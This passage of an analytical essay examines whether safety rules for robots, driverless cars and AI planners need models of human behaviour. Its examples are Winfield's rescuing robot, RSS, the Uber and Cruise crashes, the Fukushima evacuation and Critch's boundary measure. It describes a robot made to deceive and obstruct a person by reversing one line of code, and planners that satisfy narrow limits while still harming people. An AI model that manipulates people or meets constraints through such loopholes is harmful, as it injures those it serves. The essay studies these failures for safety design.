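Winfield described the result on his blog as a "minimally ethical robot", and he and his colleagues don't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. The experiment also made prediction very easy, because H always turned away from obstacles and covered only about 70 centimetres in the ten seconds that A looked ahead. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 metres in that time and may turn, stop or speed up. They might also step backwards into the hole if a robot suddenly blocked their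 path.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A robot that must not injure people can nearly always comply by stopping or keeping away. It doesn't need to predict where a nearby worker is going, because it can assume a maximum walking speed in any direction. That limit only has to hold for the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to stop. If two workers approach at once, stopping protects both.

A duty to prevent injury removes that option. In the example with the hole, standing still scores 10 for the person, the worst possible result. The robot has to predict whether this person, on this path, will come to harm unless it acts.

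A worst-case bound can't replace the prediction here. Suppose the designers allowed for anything a person might do, instead of assuming that the person will walk straight on. Someone who has bumped into the robot could still walk around it and fall into the hole, so the danger to the person would be 10 in every row of the table. Under the robot's rule, all four moves would then count as equally dangerous for the person, and the robot would pick the one that kept it out of trouble. Allowing for the worst case makes a robot safer when it only has to avoid causing harm, but it would stop this robot from ever rescuing anybody. Winfield and colleagues didn't test this version, but the result follows from their rule.

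A robot that tries to stop people falling into a pit also has to consider their preferences sooner than one that only keeps its own distance from the pit. A maintenance worker may climb in on purpose, and a robot that sees only a body heading for a hole would keep getting in the way. To avoid this, it would have to know what the worker intends, or at least recognise a ladder and a tool bag.

The distinction isn't absolute, because some ways of preventing harm don't require predictions about particular people. The factory could cover the hole or put a railing around it, which would protect everyone, whatever they were doing and however many came at once. Prediction becomes necessary when such general protection is missing or has failed, and a machine has to intervene for one person at one moment. It can also be necessary to avoid causing harm when stopping is dangerous, as it would be for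 a robot helping to hold up a heavy beam.

ARIA's comparison with doing nothing covers only the first half of Asimov's law, so an AI at the ammonia plant would not have to help if a passing tanker lorry crashed and leaked gas into the town. A limit on the plant's own emissions would not apply to that leak. If the company wanted the AI to help, by sounding the siren or telling people which way to go, the AI or its verifier would need to predict how the residents would respond.

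A duty to rescue people also makes it harder to keep knowledge about them out of the planner. In Winfield and colleagues' design, the simulation and the ethical rule run beside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without them. This resembles a planner with a separate verifier. A verifier that only rejects dangerous plans can't produce a rescue unless the planner proposes one. The 2014 robot avoided this problem because its arena was tiny. Its candidate moves were mostly points on a 6-by-5 grid, so they were likely to include a blocking move even if nothing in the grid referred to people. An AI that chooses among millions of possible plans for a chemical plant is unlikely to come up with a good evacuation by accident. Either the planner has to understand that people are in danger, or someone has to write the emergency plans in advance and let the verifier choose one.

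### One changed line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed what else a robot can do with a model like this. They used two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall, one of which again stood in for a person. The arena had a right button and a wrong button, and only the assistant robot knew which was which. About once a second, the assistant compared five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button.

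To predict the results, it worked out which button the person was heading for from the direction of her movement. It also assumed that she would believe it if it pointed to a button and would go there. It then scored each outcome by how far from the wrong button she would end up:

> Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (distance in metres − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 if she ends up on the wrong button and almost 1 if she is a metre away from it. The assistant chose the option with the highest score, if its choice made enough of a difference. When she headed for the wrong button, it pointed to the right one and she changed course. It left her alone if she was already going the right way.

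Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that decides whose score counts. When the assistant used the score for its own final position, it became competitive, going to the right button whatever the person did and blocking her if she was going there too. When they put a minus sign in front of her score, it became aggressive, pointing to the wrong button whenever she was about to choose correctly and doing nothing when she was already making a mistake.

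This is a working example of Kumar and Garrabrant's hypothetical argument about a reversed sign. It is also a small example of how close modelling people is to manipulating them. The assumption that the person follows the robot's pointing lets the robot either help or mislead her. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves call the result hardly surprising. The experiment doesn't show how easily a robot could mislead real people, because the researchers programmed the "person" to believe the robot.

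The simpler safety rules are harder for a saboteur to turn into instructions to harm people. A fence has no objective whose sign could be reversed. Removing the speed limit from a robot arm makes it dangerous to anyone nearby, but doesn't make it target them. Vanderelst and Winfield similarly accept that attackers can also break into robots without ethical rules, but they think turning such a robot into a weapon is much harder. They conclude that the risk raises "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, including driverless cars.

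That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which didn't measure how many people a rescuing robot might save or how often someone would manage to corrupt one. Some machines, such as driverless cars, also need to predict people's behavior to do their ordinary work, so leaving out a duty to rescue wouldn't remove the predictor that an attacker could misuse. The argument is stronger for a factory robot, which can work safely behind a fence or at a low speed without predicting what anyone will do.

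As a defence, Vanderelst and Winfield consider having the robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and work without them if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined attacker. The robot would also have to be safe without those rules, so its distance and speed limits would need to be in a separate part of the system that someone who had altered the ethical rules could not reach.

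## Driverless cars and assumptions about how people move

A factory can protect workers by fencing off a robot or stopping it whenever someone comes close. These measures are impractical for cars on city streets, because pedestrians are often within a metre or two of moving traffic, and a car that stopped for each of them would barely move. Driverless cars are therefore a harder test of whether rules about distance and speed can protect people from a machine that doesn't predict what they will do.

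Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a prominent attempt at such rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof of safety because test drives can't provide enough evidence. By their rough estimate, a company would have to drive 30 billion miles to show that its cars were a thousand times less likely than human drivers to have a fatal accident. It would have to start again whenever it changed a line of the planning software.

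### How far behind to drive

RSS requires a car to keep far enough behind the car in front that it won't hit it even if the leader suddenly brakes hard. The minimum gap is:

> Safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and u is the speed of the leader. The follower takes a time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the leader brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

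Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower has a response time of 1 second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s². The leader brakes at 8 m/s².

- While responding, the follower covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
- It needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
- The leader covers 20² / 16 = 25 metres before it stops.

The follower must therefore stay 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres behind. If the gap becomes smaller, the follower must start braking within its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the leader doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed the result for this front-to-back direction with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

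The rule allows for everything the driver in front might do up to a limit, like the nondeterministic models in guaranteed safe AI. The car doesn't predict what she will do, and it keeps the same distance whether she is on an empty road or passing a playground with a ball rolling towards the kerb.

### Who decides what is reasonable

The limit B is lower than the hardest braking physically possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a driver who allowed for the extreme worst case could not drive at all, so RSS allows only for "reasonable" worst cases. The table shows how B changes the gap in the example. The last column assumes that every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

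| Hardest braking expected from the leader | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 31.5 m | 2,000 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,090 |
| No limit (the leader could stop instantly) | 81.5 m | 840 |

With the lowest limit, the road carries more than twice as many cars as with no limit. But if the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², a follower that responds as slowly as the rule permits will hit it at about 14 metres per second. Whoever chooses B must estimate how hard people brake and decide how much risk to accept for faster traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose it, in which case the car, like the ammonia plant's planner, would receive only a number.

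*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Public preferences therefore affect the number too.

The assumptions about pedestrians contain more knowledge of people. For someone standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a response time of half a second and a maximum acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The car must then be able to avoid a circle around the pedestrian with a radius of 50 centimetres. They note that the sprinter Usain Bolt can accelerate at about 3 m/s², so a fit person could exceed their limit. More importantly, the circle is this small only because they assume that the pedestrian will also notice the danger and stop. Someone looking at a phone who accelerated at the same rate to 1 metre per second and kept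 walking would leave the circle after three quarters of a second.

Other assumptions concern whether people obey the rules. The car may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement, so it can pass at normal speed. It may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked car won't run out in front of it. These assumptions save a lot of time. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within five metres only at 17 km/h or less, so it would have to pass every parked van that slowly if it allowed for a child five metres ahead. But children do run into roads, and RSS lets the assumed speeds of hidden road users vary from place to place. A regulator could therefore require more caution outside a school, though it would need to know how children behave to do this well.

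The "reasonable" worst-case assumptions in RSS are therefore a very crude human model by the definition used here. They cover how quickly people notice cars, how fast they can move and which rules they usually obey. They don't cover how bodies are injured, because RSS is designed to prevent every collision, which doesn't require predicting which ones would injure someone.

RSS also isn't a casualty constraint, because it limits only the accidents that the car is responsible for. If the pedestrian at the red light steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car may kill her without breaking any of the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the rules, but young children can't be relied on to follow them.

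One of the rules goes beyond avoiding blame. A car must prevent an accident if it can do so without causing another, even if somebody else is at fault. Like Winfield's rescuing robot, RSS uses a prediction for this. The prediction is that the other road user will continue much as before, and the car looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car, travelling at about 44 mph, detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

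The car's software used these labels to predict where she would go. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the record of her earlier movements. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary or moving along the next lane while she was walking across the road towards the car's path.

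The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict, based on someone's speed, that they would cross away from a crosswalk, as long as it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian. But it did not assign such people the goal of crossing, and it did not recognise Herzberg as a person.

Uber's car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the human operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking at her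 phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture.

The car mainly lacked knowledge about human behaviour, namely that people cross roads wherever it suits them. It also failed to register that a person was there. However, it didn't need a sophisticated model of pedestrians to avoid her. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact. Even with a full second to respond, it could have stopped in about 48 metres without exceeding its own braking limit. The car could have stopped in time if it had simply kept a record of where the object had been and assumed that the object would keep moving in the same direction.

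In this case, a bad model of behaviour may have been worse than none. The assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes allowed the car to disregard an object that was approaching its path. A worst-case rule that allowed for any object moving sideways at walking pace would have made the car slow down for Herzberg, however the software classified her. Designers want predictions because such a rule would also have made the car slow down for every cyclist in the next lane.

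Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history after its label changed. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is Uber's own claim about a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

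### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from engineering consultants. The woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

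The car stopped, but about a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Before the impact, the car had used machine learning to predict that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, so it more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing in front of it. The prediction was correct, though Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Half a second after she left the lane, the car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software didn't account for collisions between other road users, so the car didn't prepare for her to come back into its lane.

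A human driver might have anticipated this, but the car could have avoided hitting her without anticipating it. The consultants calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It sent the command to brake about half a second after she re-entered. RSS's limits on pedestrians would not have covered her movement either, because they describe how fast people can accelerate by themselves, and a Nissan had thrown her.

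After the impact, the missing knowledge was mostly about location. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the consultants found errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. The software concluded that something had hit the side of the car. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and her body made a wheel spin, but the software didn't link these signs to the pedestrian it had been tracking a few seconds earlier. It also lacked the basic knowledge that someone who has just been run over may still be under the car.

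Cruise's designers meant the pull-over to make the car safer. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee minimal risk. Being out of traffic was a physical proxy for safety, and this time the car hurt someone by pulling over.

A different physical rule, keeping the car still after any collision until a person had checked the scene, could have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see that it had hit a pedestrian, information the car lacked. Cruise told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. But standing still can also cause harm. When the car stopped, one of its tyres was resting on the woman's leg, and somebody had to work out how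 to free her.

### What the injury rates show

Researchers judge how dangerous driverless cars are overall by comparing the crash rates of whole fleets with those of human drivers, since two crashes are too few to show this. The best data come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars also rely on learned predictions of how road users will move.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and compares the rates of eleven types of crash with human rates, which the researchers calculated from police reports and state mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the main results as 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, and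 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, July 2026) is an independent comparison of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. The institute is a US research group funded by insurers, and it does not describe the study as peer-reviewed. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. This second reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but that figure is based on few miles.

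Companies and human drivers report crashes differently, so the IIHS researchers had to decide which of Waymo's crashes an ordinary person would have reported. They counted only 64 such crashes in driverless operation. They could not calculate rates for Cruise or any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The companies that keep their mileage private may also have worse records.

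Waymo has since released figures for more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. EVwire reports that the company claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 45. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 48 for human drivers. The difference is too large to be luck, but it depends on the company's choice of benchmark.

These results are good evidence that cars that predict people's behaviour can injure far fewer people than human drivers do. They undermine any argument that such predictions make a car too dangerous to use. But they don't show that the predictions are necessary, because neither study includes a fleet that drives without them. Waymo's cars also don't get drunk, tired or distracted, and they have sensors facing in every direction. A car that had the same sensors but followed only worst-case rules might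 have injured as few people, or fewer, while taking much longer to reach its destination.

The rates can also miss rare failures. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in San Francisco could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At one crash per 100 million miles, a fleet has about a 60% chance of driving 50 million miles without such a crash. A fleet can therefore have an excellent safety record even if its cars have a gap in their knowledge of people.

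Researchers could test whether a driverless car needs a model of human behaviour by running it in a simulator with and without its predictions. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that is accurate for one style of driving may be wrong for another, because human road users respond to how a car drives. For example, pedestrians might learn that a very cautious car always stops, and start walking out in front of it. The researchers would therefore need a good model of human behaviour to run the test.

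Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash. Koopman describes how, before the San Francisco accident, the city had complained that Cruise's cars were blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency crews. A car that stops in front of an ambulance because its software can't determine what to do can still keep every distance that RSS requires. If the patient dies on the way to hospital, the death won't appear in the car's injury statistics.

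## The Fukushima evacuation and what a radiation limit left out

The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station showed that a safety figure can leave out far more harm than a blocked ambulance causes. The authorities evacuated people to protect them from radiation, and the doses stayed low. But many people died or fell ill after leaving, and a measure of radiation dose doesn't include those deaths and illnesses.

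### From a distance to a dose

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power that cooled the reactors. UNSCEAR's *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident*, which the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation released in 2021, describes how the evacuation rule developed:

- Late on 11 March the government ordered everyone within 3 km to leave, and the next day it extended the order to 20 km.
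- On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors. Ten days later it advised them to start leaving voluntarily.
- From April it also cleared places beyond 20 km where people might receive more than 20 millisieverts (mSv) within a year.

The first rule was an ordinary keep-out zone, which officials could draw before they knew how much radioactive material had escaped or where it had gone. The second followed the contamination, which was heavy to the north-west, well outside the circle. Officials needed measurements from the ground to apply it, as well as assumptions about how people live, such as how long they spend indoors, where the dose is lower.

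The millisievert measures *effective dose*, which adds up the radiation each organ absorbs and gives more weight to the organs that radiation harms most. People in Japan receive about 2.2 mSv a year from natural sources. Like the concentration limits for ammonia, a dose limit reduces a model of the human body to one number. For radiation, the model gives the probability of cancer, and much of the evidence for the model comes from atomic bomb survivors.

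UNSCEAR expects two or three cancers among the 174 emergency workers who received the highest doses, averaging about 140 mSv, in addition to about 70 that would have occurred anyway. If risk is proportional to dose, as radiation protection normally assumes, 20 mSv would cause about one extra cancer per 500 such workers. The figure would be different for children. This calculation doesn't include the effects of moving people to avoid the dose.

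### The doses stayed low

UNSCEAR estimates that adult evacuees received average first-year doses ranging from less than 0.05 to about 6 mSv, depending on where they lived and when they left. The more heavily exposed people in each group generally received two to three times their group's average, which is still below 20 mSv. In the worst-affected places, the evacuation reduced adults' doses by up to about 40 mSv, so many of them would have exceeded the limit if they had stayed.

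The committee found no documented health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation, but its models imply between 10 and 50 extra lifetime cases of leukaemia among people who were under six or not yet born. About 640 cases would be expected in this group anyway, so the increase would probably be too small to detect.

Thyroid cancer is more contentious. By the end of 2025, screening of people who were young at the time of the accident had found 367 confirmed or suspected cases, according to Fukushima Prefecture's progress report, *ふくしま復興のあゆみ* (2026). UNSCEAR attributes the high rate to very sensitive ultrasound equipment. Screening in three unexposed prefectures found thyroid lumps just as often, and the first four rounds in Fukushima found only one cancer in a child who was under five when the accident happened, the age group most affected after Chernobyl. A few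 researchers still see a link with radiation, and Kataoka calls UNSCEAR's assessment "unilateral" in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, an article for the campaign group Citizens' Nuclear Information Center. The age pattern and the comparison with other prefectures make UNSCEAR's explanation more likely, though few people had their thyroid doses measured individually.

### Deaths after the disaster

Japan officially recognises *disaster-related deaths*, in which someone's injuries from the disaster got worse or the physical strain of life as an evacuee led to a fatal illness. The latest count by the Reconstruction Agency (復興庁), *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), runs to the end of 2025. These are its figures for the three worst-affected prefectures:

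| Prefecture | Disaster-related deaths | Aged 66 or over | More than a year after the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | 2,350 | 2,112 | 939 (40%) |
| Miyagi | 932 | 810 | 24 (3%) |
| Iwate | 472 | 406 | 33 (7%) |

The tsunami also drove many people from their homes in Miyagi and Iwate, but almost all disaster-related deaths there came within a year. In Fukushima, such deaths continued for much longer, which fits the idea that years of displacement after the nuclear accident were partly to blame.

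The 2,350 is not a count of people killed by the nuclear evacuation, however, since it includes some who had lost their homes to the earthquake or tsunami. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* explains that "disaster-related death" is a legal term rather than a medical one. Bereaved families have to apply, and local committees decide without uniform standards and sometimes without a medical evaluation. A generous committee would make the total too high, while families who never apply make it too low.

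### The nursing homes

Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, avoided the problem of certification by counting all deaths. They compared death rates among 715 residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma in the five years before the earthquake and the months after it. The rate rose from about 15 to 40 deaths per 100 person-years, a factor of 2.7 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.5). Of the 328 residents at the time of the earthquake, 75 died during the follow-up, compared with about 28 expected at the earlier rate.

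These homes were in the zone where the government had told people to stay indoors but had not ordered an evacuation. The homes moved everyone anyway because of fear of radiation and shortages of food, petrol and medical supplies.

The results varied widely between homes. After adjustment for age, sex and level of care, the risk of death nearly tripled in one home. In another it fell to 0.77 times its earlier level, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This second home looked after people in rehabilitation, had medical care on site and moved its residents once, in suitable vehicles and with government help. Three of the other homes moved without that help to places that weren't ready for them, where residents slept on thin mattresses and medical supplies stopped for three days. A fourth had good vehicles and official support, but its residents were frailer and their risk of death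 still more than doubled.

Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group that stayed, so they can't separate the effect of moving from the effects of the earthquake and the shortages. Two of the homes with the largest increases in mortality had no heating and poor food supplies before they left, and staying might have killed people too. The first move was about twice as deadly as later ones, but that may be partly because the frailest residents didn't survive it.

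The evidence about hospitals is more direct. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 50 patients died during or soon after evacuation, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia. Staff had hurried them onto buses, which interrupted their medical care. The patients had not received excessive doses of radiation.

*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* compares the two dangers by lost life expectancy, calculated for 191 residents and 184 staff at three homes. The residents lost 11,000 days of life in total to the rapid evacuation, or about 58 days each. Residents and staff together would have lost 1,100 days from exposure to 20 mSv, or about three days each, and 5,800 days from 100 mSv. If everyone had waited until 20 June and then left in an orderly way, all 375 people would have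 lost only 27 days in total to radiation in the meantime. As with the mortality data, some of the deaths counted in the estimate for rapid evacuation may have had other causes. But even if moving caused only a fifth of the loss, it would have done more harm than a dose at the 20 mSv limit.

### The J-value

Another line of criticism concerns the years that followed. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, asked whether long-term relocation was worth its cost. They used the J-value, where J stands for judgement:

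> J = cost of a safety measure / most that it is reasonable to spend on the life expectancy it saves

The method calculates the denominator, the most that is reasonable to spend, from a quality-of-life index that rises with income and life expectancy. Spending on safety lowers income and raises life expectancy, and the maximum is the point at which the gain in life expectancy no longer makes up for the lost income. A measure with a J-value above 1 costs more than this maximum. For example, if relocation costs $100,000 per person and adds an average of one month to each person's life, and the method sets the maximum for that month at $10,000, J is 10 and the relocation isn't justified.

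Waddington and colleagues found that the J-value didn't support the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after Fukushima. For Chernobyl, it supported relocating at most 22% of the 335,000 people who moved. They concluded that authorities should use relocation "sparingly if at all" after a major nuclear accident. In a separate cost-benefit study of the Fukushima policies, Oka found that most cost more than 100 million yen for each year of life saved.

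This verdict applies only to long-term or permanent moves, so it doesn't show that the emergency order of 12 March was a mistake. It also depends on how people trade money against length of life. The index uses one formula for everybody, so preferences enter the decision only as a population average. A parent who would give up far more income to keep a child away from contaminated ground isn't making an error, and neither is a farmer who would accept a higher dose to stay.

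### In defence of the decisions

The officials who gave the first orders didn't have the dose estimates that their critics use. Explosions damaged three reactor buildings between 12 and 15 March, and most of the automatic radiation monitors in the prefecture had lost power or communications. The emergency plans covered only the area within 8 to 10 km of the plant, according to *Evacuation after a nuclear accident*, a review of three major accidents. An order to leave can be reasonable when a much larger release is possible, even if the release never happens. This is a good defence of the decisions in March 2011, but a weaker defence of keeping people away for years, because officials later had detailed measurements.

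Nobody can observe the doses that people avoided, either, so UNSCEAR estimates them with a model. It estimates that the evacuation spared infants in some places a thyroid dose of up to about 500 milligrays (the unit for radiation absorbed by an organ), while the average dose that evacuated infants received was at most about 30. The low doses among evacuees are partly a result of the evacuation, so they don't prove that it was unnecessary. The case against a hurried evacuation is therefore strong for an 88-year-old who needs constant care and much weaker for a baby, though the same orders covered both.

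Specialists in radiation protection would add that they never meant a dose limit to work alone. One of their basic principles is that a protective measure must do more good than harm. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommended a range of 20 to 100 mSv for emergencies, and the Japanese government chose the lowest value. A stricter limit isn't necessarily safer, because complying with it also does harm. But this defence supports the main point, because officials can't weigh that harm against the benefit using the dose alone.

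Guidance has since changed to take more account of this harm. The commission's 2020 advice on large nuclear accidents discusses the social, economic and psychological effects of protective measures as well as radiation. Under Japan's current guidelines, people within about 5 km of a plant should evacuate before a release, and people between 5 and 30 km away should shelter first and leave if measurements require it. Patients who might not survive a hurried journey can stay in a building protected against radiation until transport and a place to receive them are ready.

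### What the planners needed to know

An AI at the ammonia plant could repeat this mistake if its limit applied to the gas that residents breathe. It could meet that limit by fixing the leak or by emptying the town, and if evacuation cost the company less, it might evacuate the town for every faulty valve. It couldn't meet a limit on the gas at the fence by evacuating, because moving the residents wouldn't change the reading. The designers can prevent some of the harm by choosing where to measure.

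A casualty constraint would also have covered the deaths in the nursing homes and hospitals, which the dose limit missed, but only if it counted deaths from every cause and not just radiation. Other harms need a welfare constraint. UNSCEAR reports that high blood pressure and diabetes became more common among evacuees but not among people who stayed, and that evacuees suffered especially from anxiety, depression and problem drinking. Several studies found no connection between these psychological effects and radiation dose. UNSCEAR's mandate excludes distress from lost homes and livelihoods, though the committee acknowledges that these losses can have major effects.

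Many of those losses have lasted. The prefecture still counted 22,625 evacuees in May 2026, and in the town of Futaba the residency rate was 5.1%. By March 2025, farming had resumed on only 52.9% of the land in the twelve municipalities that had been under evacuation orders or similar instructions. Some of the damage came from fear of contamination among people who lived far from the plant. Prices for the prefecture's produce fell, tourists stayed away, and a fishery or an orchard could lose its customers.

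Planners could have prevented much of the harm to patients without a detailed model of anyone's mind. They could have identified the patients not to rush by using statistics on how often frail people die after a move, broken down by age and level of care. They could also have used a physical proxy for the danger of moving, such as a rule that no patient leaves until a heated vehicle, a nurse to travel with them and a bed with medical supplies at the destination are ready.

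The planners did need to know something about behaviour. Almost everyone in Minamisoma left within a short time, including people the government had told only to stay indoors, and a nursing home can't shelter its residents for long if its suppliers have gone. But the planners could have assumed the worst case, in which all deliveries stopped, and stocked the homes for several weeks, without having to predict which lorry driver would be too frightened to make a delivery.

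Statistics would have helped less with the choice between staying and leaving for good. Two neighbours of the same age and facing the same dose may reasonably choose differently if one has grandchildren in the house and the other has lived alone on the same farm for sixty years. Once relocation was expected to last years, officials could have asked residents which they preferred.

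## Protecting the boundary of the body instead of welfare

Much of the harm from the Fukushima evacuation depended on what people wanted, which is hard to write into a rule. Some AI safety researchers hope to avoid this problem by forbidding an AI to cross people's boundaries. A person's physical boundary is roughly the skin, and some researchers add a mental boundary that manipulation would cross. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) compares this to leaving a bacterium's membrane intact, which we can do without knowing the bacterium's preferences. If this worked for people, a casualty constraint would not need a model of what anyone values.

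### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple proposed the underlying idea before he joined ARIA, when he wrote online as "davidad". *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) calls it the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, where "deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions. The hypothesis is that people could write down an understandable set of features of the future, each scoring zero when nothing bad of that kind happens and below zero otherwise, and that humanity would very probably survive if every score stayed near zero. It also holds that keeping the scores there is feasible with technology that science could achieve.

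Dalrymple has compared this to protecting someone's hearing, since you can keep the sound below 80 decibels without understanding music. The rules have to be stronger than "don't kill everyone", but they can be much weaker than a full account of human values. He meant this approach as a stopgap, perhaps for some decades, while people worked on the harder problem.

Dalrymple also preferred a formal rule to having an AI ask people whether they approve of an outcome. He argued that people's informal judgements are inconsistent, and that laws that draw bright lines around definitely bad things seem to have reduced those things. But he didn't expect prohibitions to be enough. His rule would also include a welfare constraint guaranteeing some good things, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living.

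### Measuring an intrusion

These researchers represent a boundary mathematically as a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If you know the values of the blanket variables, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the example of light, which affects your brain only through your eyes.

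The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed the version that Dalrymple relies on. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world at each moment t into four parts:

- V, the interior, which he calls the viscera;
- A, the active boundary, which the interior mostly controls and which carries out actions;
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls and which carries perceptions;
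- E, the environment, meaning everything else.

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much. He calls the inward leak *infiltration*:

> Infiltration = Agg over t of Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Mut stands for conditional mutual information. It measures how much knowing the environment would improve your prediction of a person's interior and actions one step later, if you already knew her interior and both parts of her boundary. Agg combines the values from each step, for example by taking their average or maximum. Critch defines the outward leak similarly, and others have linked that leak to privacy.

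A made-up example covers a single step. A resident is at home, and her passive boundary consists of what she sees, hears and smells.

| What happens | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| A visitor comes with probability 1/2 and always rings the bell, which she hears | 0 bits |
| An odourless gas fills the room with probability 1/2 and always knocks her out | 1 bit |
| The same gas knocks her out only half the time | 0.31 bits |
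| The gas comes with probability 1/1,000 and always knocks her out | 0.01 bits |
| The gas is certain to come and always knocks her out | 0 bits |
| The gas comes with probability 1/2, and an alarm always warns her, but she can't get out | 0 bits |

The first two results are what we would want, since the bell reaches her through her senses and the gas bypasses them. But the last two show that infiltration measures information, not damage. Infiltration is low when the gas is certain, because its presence adds no information, and when the alarm sounds, because her ears already carry that information. A planner that only had to keep infiltration low could therefore still gas her, as long as it did so every time or warned her first. Counting her lungs as part of the boundary wouldn't help, because the formula would then treat the gas in them as known.

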